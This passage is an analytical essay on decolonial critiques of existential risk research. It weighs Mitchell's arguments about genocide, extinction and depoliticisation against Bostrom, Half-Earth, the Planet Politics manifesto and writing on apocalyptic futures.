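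Schuster and Woods want to expand the meaning of "existential" to include this kind of violence. More radically, Mitchell wants to change what people count as a loss. Expanding the category would put genocide and human extinction under one name, but people could still ask which is bigger.

*Calamity Theory* also discusses Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher whose work on responsibility followed the Second World War. Jonas thought people must not endanger "an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", but had no duty to give later generations a perfect life or astronomical benefits. This duty is equally strong whether the estimate of future lives is 10^16 or 10^52. A follower of Jonas can therefore treat extinction as uniquely bad without regarding a genocide as a minor loss.

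### If everyone dies, every people dies

One simple reply to Mitchell is that human extinction would kill the Inuit too, and would end every other world that has people in it, including those Mitchell most wants to protect. The careers organization 80,000 Hours argues in *The case for reducing existential risks* that people can go on solving their other problems for as long as civilization lasts, and that extinction would end that chance. Inuit could win an apology decades after the killings because there were still Inuit to demand one. Even someone who cared only about particular worlds would therefore have reason to fear extinction more than the loss of any one of them.

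Mitchell has little reason to resist this, and Theriault and Mitchell say that they do not want readers to disregard warnings of mass extinction. The reply holds for every people, though Mitchell's worlds also include animals, some of which might do better without humans.

It shows which outcome is worst, but people mostly choose between actions that change probabilities, and in those choices the arithmetic gives small peoples almost no weight. Take a people of ten thousand. On Bostrom's lowest estimate of future lives, 10^16, their deaths count as much as a rise in extinction risk of 10^4 / 10^16, or one ten-billionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure so small a change, so a guess about the long-run effects of saving them would count for more than their lives. Bostrom accepts something similar on a larger scale. He writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter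 more for its effect on total existential risk, good or bad, than for its direct benefit. Genocide may well increase existential risk by spreading war and distrust. If so, anyone using the arithmetic would oppose it, but mainly because of its effects on everyone else.

Bostrom, however, offers his rule of maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. Preventing genocide could be one of them, although he does not say how much weight it would have. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that researchers have inflated the value of reducing such risks. If he is right, the loss of a small people matters somewhat more by comparison, even if one does not adopt Mitchell's idea of a world.

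The other part of the reply is that impartial counting favors no group. This is a virtue, and many colonial officials would have behaved better if they had practiced it. However, a count of individuals gives a people no weight beyond that of its members. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, an equal number of equally good lives somewhere else, or a thousand years later, would fully make up for the loss of a people. Mitchell denies this by calling worlds irreplaceable.

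A defender of Bostrom could relax the assumptions and give every people some additional value. Extinction would then look even worse, because it would end all existing peoples and prevent new ones from forming. But the defender would still be adding up the value of peoples, so enough new peoples in the future could compensate for one destroyed today. Mitchell could not accept that, however large the additional value.

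### Choosing between losses

Anyone who refuses to put losses on one scale needs another way to choose which to prevent when they cannot prevent them all. Neither Duffy nor Fibisan reports finding one in *Revenant Ecologies*. Mitchell says more about who should judge a loss. They want outsiders to take local knowledge seriously and to understand a killing through the norms of the people it harms, much as the truth commission did with the dogs. This works when the loss concerns one people. If two peoples each stand to lose their world and a government can protect only one, judging by each people's norms will probably lead to different answers. *Democratising Risk* recommends stating moral assumptions openly and making judgments more democratic. This would at least produce a decision, but a vote would again favor the larger people.

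Mitchell does not need to rank losses in every case. The police could have spared the dogs and found another way to keep the settlements safe, without anyone giving up protection against extinction. People can agree that nobody may destroy a world even if they disagree about which worlds are more valuable, just as they can outlaw murder without ranking the victims.

A rule against destroying worlds gives less guidance about how to spend money. A government might have to divide a budget between detecting asteroids, preparing for pandemics and helping Inuit in Nunavik to keep dog teams again. It would have to compare these even though choosing one over another would not destroy anyone's world. Bostrom's method would let it choose, but Nunavik would almost never get the money.

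## Who causes extinction, and what Mitchell proposes instead

Mitchell's third argument is that writers on extinction depoliticise it, which makes it hard to ask who is responsible. For example, a government can divide a budget between asteroids, pandemics and dog teams without asking who killed the dogs. Mitchell made this argument most directly with Noah Theriault in the lexicon entry *Extinction*.

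### Everyone's fault and everyone's fate

Theriault and Mitchell first criticise the use of "we" in a climate essay by David Wallace-Wells. He ends the essay by arguing that since "we've found a way to engineer our own doomsday", we will surely engineer a way out. Taken literally, this makes a farmer in Bangladesh as responsible for climate change as the owner of a coal mine. Theriault and Mitchell suspect that the "we" who will escape is a smaller group, almost certainly modern Western readers. Such stories also treat humanity as the "undifferentiated victim", and if everyone is both culprit and victim, nobody in particular has harmed anybody else.

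Theriault and Mitchell argue that Western colonialism and capitalism are the main forces behind extinction around the world, and that writers like Wallace-Wells leave both unquestioned. They also see a danger in treating extinction as a common fate, because colonists used to say that Indigenous peoples, and animals such as wolves and bison, were bound to disappear. Hunters shot the bison of the American plains by the million, and the herds would not have vanished otherwise.

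In the last step, people who ignore the causes of extinction offer remedies that leave those causes in place. Theriault and Mitchell's example is the market in biodiversity. Economists price ecosystems to give governments a financial reason to conserve them, and some describe an ecosystem as a "bank" or an "insurance policy". Investors can trade derivatives that amount to bets against the extinction of a life form. Conservation in one place can "offset" damage that rich countries in the global North do in another. Theriault and Mitchell object that such schemes turn relations between living things into capital and make their destruction profitable for global elites, and that poorer people and other beings end up in "sacrifice zones" or conservation enclosures.

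This example supports the last step much better than the first. An offset scheme can identify one company, measure the damage and charge the company for it, without blaming humanity in general. But it doesn't address whether the company should have done the damage at all. People can therefore know exactly who caused a loss and still choose a remedy that lets the culprit continue. Theriault and Mitchell also do not connect these markets to anything Wallace-Wells recommends, so they have shown two separate faults in how people respond to extinction, but not that one leads to the other.

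### Half-Earth and the politics of emergency

In *Revenant Ecologies*, Mitchell applies the argument to a much larger remedy, the biologist E. O. Wilson's proposal in *Half-Earth* (2016) that people set aside half of the planet for other species. The bookseller NHBS lists Mitchell's sixth chapter as "From 'Human Extinction' to 'Half-Earth'", so the chapter treats fear for humanity and this plan for wildlife as parts of one subject. Duffy regards Half-Earth as a rising idea and sees its logic in parts of "30x30", the international commitment to protect 30% of land and sea by 2030.

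As Duffy summarises her chapter, Mitchell argues that people who believe time is running out will accept drastic measures, which can entrench the existing distribution of power when their picture of the future is already Eurocentric. She finds that Half-Earth presents Black and Indigenous communities and other communities of color as backward, aggressive or indifferent to the environment. Fibisan reports a related complaint, that Wilson includes these communities' "cosmovisions and knowledges" mainly as myths. Conservationists who see local people as a threat to wildlife can easily come to see removing them as protection. Duffy credits the explicit warning about mass removals to several other critics of Half-Earth, whose concern Mitchell's chapter extends.

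Supporters of Half-Earth reject this picture. In an article on the website Resilience, the conservationist Gary Tabor says that the biggest misconception about Half-Earth is that "people live on one side and nature lives on the other". Many supporters want communities to change how they live on their land, and do not want to exclude them from it. Wilson's target for area does not require evictions either, since it could be met with Indigenous peoples owning and looking after a large part of the protected half.

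Half-Earth is more vulnerable to the charge that it neglects causes. According to an article in the socialist magazine Monthly Review, critics say Half-Earth and similar plans rely too heavily on protected areas at the expense of other measures. The article distinguishes direct causes of biodiversity loss, such as mining and pollution, from the economic and political conditions behind them, and both from the way capital itself operates. A park may keep a mine out of one valley, but it doesn't reduce demand for the metal, and the company can dig in the next valley instead.

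Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a similar worry in *Existential security* about emergency measures taken in the name of humanity. Tom Hobson works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field. Hobson and Corry are responding to Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 that policymakers treat the survival of humanity as a security goal. Sears relied on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by declaring that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. Traditionally, this is the state. Sears replaced it with humanity and assumed the logic of security would otherwise stay the same.

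Hobson and Corry doubt this. Humanity has no government, so someone else has to decide when it is in danger and how to respond, and the most powerful states are the obvious candidates. They fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be remote and uncertain. A state that guards against every condition in which a catastrophe might arise will always have reasons for new measures. They see where this could lead in Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", a 2019 argument about dangerous technology that they associate with global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

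They present all this as a danger and do not claim that it has happened. They consider Sears's work helpful because he at least made the field's assumptions about security explicit. They do not cite Mitchell, but they explain how speaking for humanity could give some people power over others, which Theriault and Mitchell leave vague.

### Hazards without a culprit

Some hazards, such as an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, have no colonial or capitalist cause. But if some people survived the impact, wealth would strongly affect who had food and shelter, so Theriault and Mitchell's complaint about unequal suffering would still apply.

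Knowing who caused a danger also does not settle how likely it is. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so a physicist can calculate that warming without blaming anyone. But forecasting total warming also requires estimating how much people will emit over the next fifty years, which depends on who profits from the emissions and who has the power to stop them. Hobson and Corry mention that the British prime minister met leaders of the AI industry in 2023 to discuss existential risks. A forecast of those risks similarly has to consider what a few companies are likely to do, which a forecaster who treats AI simply as humanity's creation will miss.

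The third argument is therefore strongest for dangers that people are still creating. It is of little use for astronomical dangers, but most of the catastrophes Mitchell writes about are not astronomical.

### The institutions of *Planet Politics*

In their manifesto *Planet Politics*, Burke and colleagues proposed new global institutions to stop the destruction. Their Coal Convention would ban coal mining and burning, much as existing treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. A law on "crimes against biodiversity" would treat the avoidable destruction of species or ecosystems much like genocide, and courts might regard a community of dolphins as they now regard a nation or an ethnic group. The Amazon basin, the Arctic and other great ecosystems could have the status of nations in the UN General Assembly. An Earth System Council, modelled on the Security Council, would decide by majority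 vote among representatives of states, scientists, ecosystems and groups of species.

The manifesto does badly by the standard that Mitchell applied to Wallace-Wells four years later. Its five authors write that "we" damaged the planet by transforming it into "our world", which spreads the blame as widely as "our own doomsday" does. They go further than Wallace-Wells when they write, "We need not focus on who is responsible". They also criticise an Indian environment minister for asking that developing countries get a fair share of the "carbon space" left in the atmosphere. There may be no space left, but the minister was making a point about responsibility, since richer countries had used most of that space.

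Elsewhere the same authors describe a world fractured by inequalities of power, consumption and responsibility. They note that some people prefer to call the present age the "Eurocene" rather than the "Anthropocene", and write that "we do not have a coal problem, we have a capitalism problem". So they knew that responsibility was unequal, but they may have set the question aside because they thought arguing over blame would delay action. Mitchell later warns that urgency leads people to set such questions aside.

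The urgency also made them careless. They cite the wildlife charity WWF as reporting that 52% of species went extinct between 1970 and 2010, but WWF's figure was the average decline in the size of the vertebrate populations it tracked. A few pages earlier in the manifesto, they count at least 617 vertebrate species as extinct in the wild since 1500, which is a serious loss but far less than half.

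Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden (2018), in *Anthropocene, Capitalocene and Liberal Cosmopolitan IR*, criticised the manifesto as "deeply depoliticising", the same fault that Mitchell finds in others. They say that adapting to the damage without asking what caused it is like collecting water under a leaking roof instead of fixing the hole. They prefer "Capitalocene" to "Anthropocene" because they hold one form of social organisation responsible, not human beings in general. "Singular humanity is a dangerous trope", they write, particularly in a political project that expects conflict.

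They also expect the new institutions to act mainly against weak states. Nobody is likely to force a great power to close its coal mines, but a poor country might face punishment for mining. Burke and Fishel, who co-wrote the manifesto, added in a later article that prosecutors of crimes against biodiversity would not have to prove intent. This would make it easier to convict people, including those who clear forest because they have no other land.

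The manifesto considers global inequality several times, so Chandler and colleagues overstate their case when they write that it does not, although little of this is reflected in the design of the institutions. In their alternative, a "Non-Manifesto", they refuse to support any global security measures and ask for change from the bottom up, and it is hard to see how that would close a coal mine either. They also concede that exploitation and environmental damage occurred in Communist Russia and China, not only under capitalism. This matters for Mitchell's argument too. Theriault and Mitchell mainly blame Western colonialism and capitalism, but abolishing both might leave much of the destruction in place.

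Levine, Fishel and colleagues (2017), the same five people who wrote the manifesto, replied to the criticism before it appeared in print. They deny having an "occult liberal-imperialist agenda" and say they had always wanted resistance as well as governance, with reform of international law as only one line of change. They also defend their ethics as plural as well as global. In the five points of their abstract, they defend the term "Anthropocene" but not the sentence about responsibility. Mitchell signed the reply, and so had not disowned the manifesto by the end of 2017.

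### Returning land and life

*Revenant Ecologies* instead aims to reframe extinction "as an expression of global structures of violence", a phrase Fibisan quotes from Mitchell. After questioning the concepts of extinction and biodiversity, Mitchell turns to colonial invasion and the invasive species that came with it, and then to genocide. The cases include the destruction of buffalo, the killing of the Inuit sled dogs, and the destruction of the bonds between Native Hawaiians and sharks. Mitchell also examines what they call environmental ableism, which Duffy summarizes as dumping ecological harm on people whose bodies others already regard as damaged or impure, and whose elimination can then come to seem desirable.

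Mitchell calls the alternative revenance, "the return of violenced, silenced, and eliminated life forms". A revenant is someone who comes back, usually from the dead. Revenance is a homecoming in which people, animals and ecosystems reclaim futures that violence had closed to them. According to Duffy, Mitchell does not mean restoring a landscape to an earlier state, as a rewilding project might. Revenance might bring back some of the (bio)plurality that Mitchell wants people to value.

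Land return is the most concrete part of the programme. If settlers destroyed a world by taking the land on which it depended, giving the land back is an obvious first step. Doing so addresses the question of responsibility that the manifesto leaves open, because it requires identifying who must give up the land and who has a claim to it. It also doesn't require a council to speak for the planet. But some returns will be hard, because the present occupants may be poor themselves or two peoples may claim the same land, and returning habitat will not bring back an extinct animal.

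Duffy calls the book one of the best on conservation she has read, and praises how Mitchell draws on their experience as an autistic scholar. Fibisan is also favorable, but thinks a deeper treatment of the body and of nonhuman life would have strengthened the idea of (bio)plurality. The reviewers come from conservation and literature, and neither asks whether the book describes existential risk research fairly. Researchers in that field do not seem to have replied directly to Mitchell in 2025 or 2026.

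### Futures from below

Mitchell also looks for alternatives in stories. *Revenant Ecologies* ends with literature by Black and Indigenous writers and other writers of color, and Mitchell joins "stories" and "theories" with a slash so that readers do not take the stories for mere entertainment. The earlier article with Chaudhury also showed an interest in BIPOC futurisms. The tradition also includes music. Chipato and Chandler mention the Afrofuturism of musicians such as Alice Coltrane and Sun Ra, in which artists imagine other worlds from the position of people excluded from the present one.

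Chipato and Chandler nonetheless distrust hopeful futures. (David Chandler also co-wrote the attack on the manifesto.) Many decolonial thinkers place the catastrophe in the past and admire the ways of living that helped its victims survive. Chipato and Chandler object that those ways of living still exist under racism and colonial power, so that "affirmation only serves to maintain the world as it is". They point to Marx, who did not celebrate working-class life as a model for the future because he wanted to abolish the conditions that produced it. They think critics should first concentrate on taking the present order apart.

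The objection applies to some uses of revenance. A government could, for example, praise Inuit resilience at a ceremony while spending nothing on dog teams. The objection applies less well to land return, which changes who controls the land. It is also hard to accuse Mitchell of neglecting present violence, since most of the book's chapters are about it. Chipato and Chandler's position would also be hard on people who need a forest or a river now, if they must wait for modernity to end before anyone may imagine what comes next.

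Ardana (2025), in *Whose Apocalypse?*, contrasts the sudden collapses of Western films, games and novels with the slow destruction already under way in Sumatra, Kalimantan and Papua, where peatlands burn and oil palm plantations have replaced forest. In the novel *The Road* and the *Fallout* games, he finds an emptied America that a few deserving survivors can claim without guilt. He wants to refuse that future but keep hope, by making room for worlds that people are already building, for instance through Indigenous care for land. His argument resembles Mitchell's, but his Indonesian examples make the word "white" harder to apply, since the government in Jakarta is not European, although the markets for palm oil are worldwide.

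Davidson defends the apocalypse, provided that it comes "from below". He accepts the charge of false universalism but does not conclude that everyone should stop imagining the end of the world. He argues that such visions help people oppressed by the whole social order to see their situation more clearly, and open up possibilities that ordinary politics denies them. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet", a disaster empties New York, and a Black man can eat in a hotel that would have turned him away. At the end, white survivors arrive from outside the city and the old order returns. Chipato and Chandler might consider this ending more truthful than the freedom that precedes it.

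Davidson thinks that when powerful people talk about apocalypse, they hide the choices still open to them. He mentions Silicon Valley billionaires who present bunkers or space colonies as the only way to survive nuclear war or misaligned AI, when they could use their money and influence in other ways. This is a good reason to distrust their remedies, but it is not evidence that they are wrong about the danger.

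Davidson's defence also depends on his definition of an apocalypse as a catastrophe that destroys the familiar institutions of the present. Oppressed people may have good reason to hope for one, as long as some of them live to see what replaces those institutions. Human extinction would also destroy the institutions, but it would leave nobody to reclaim the land.
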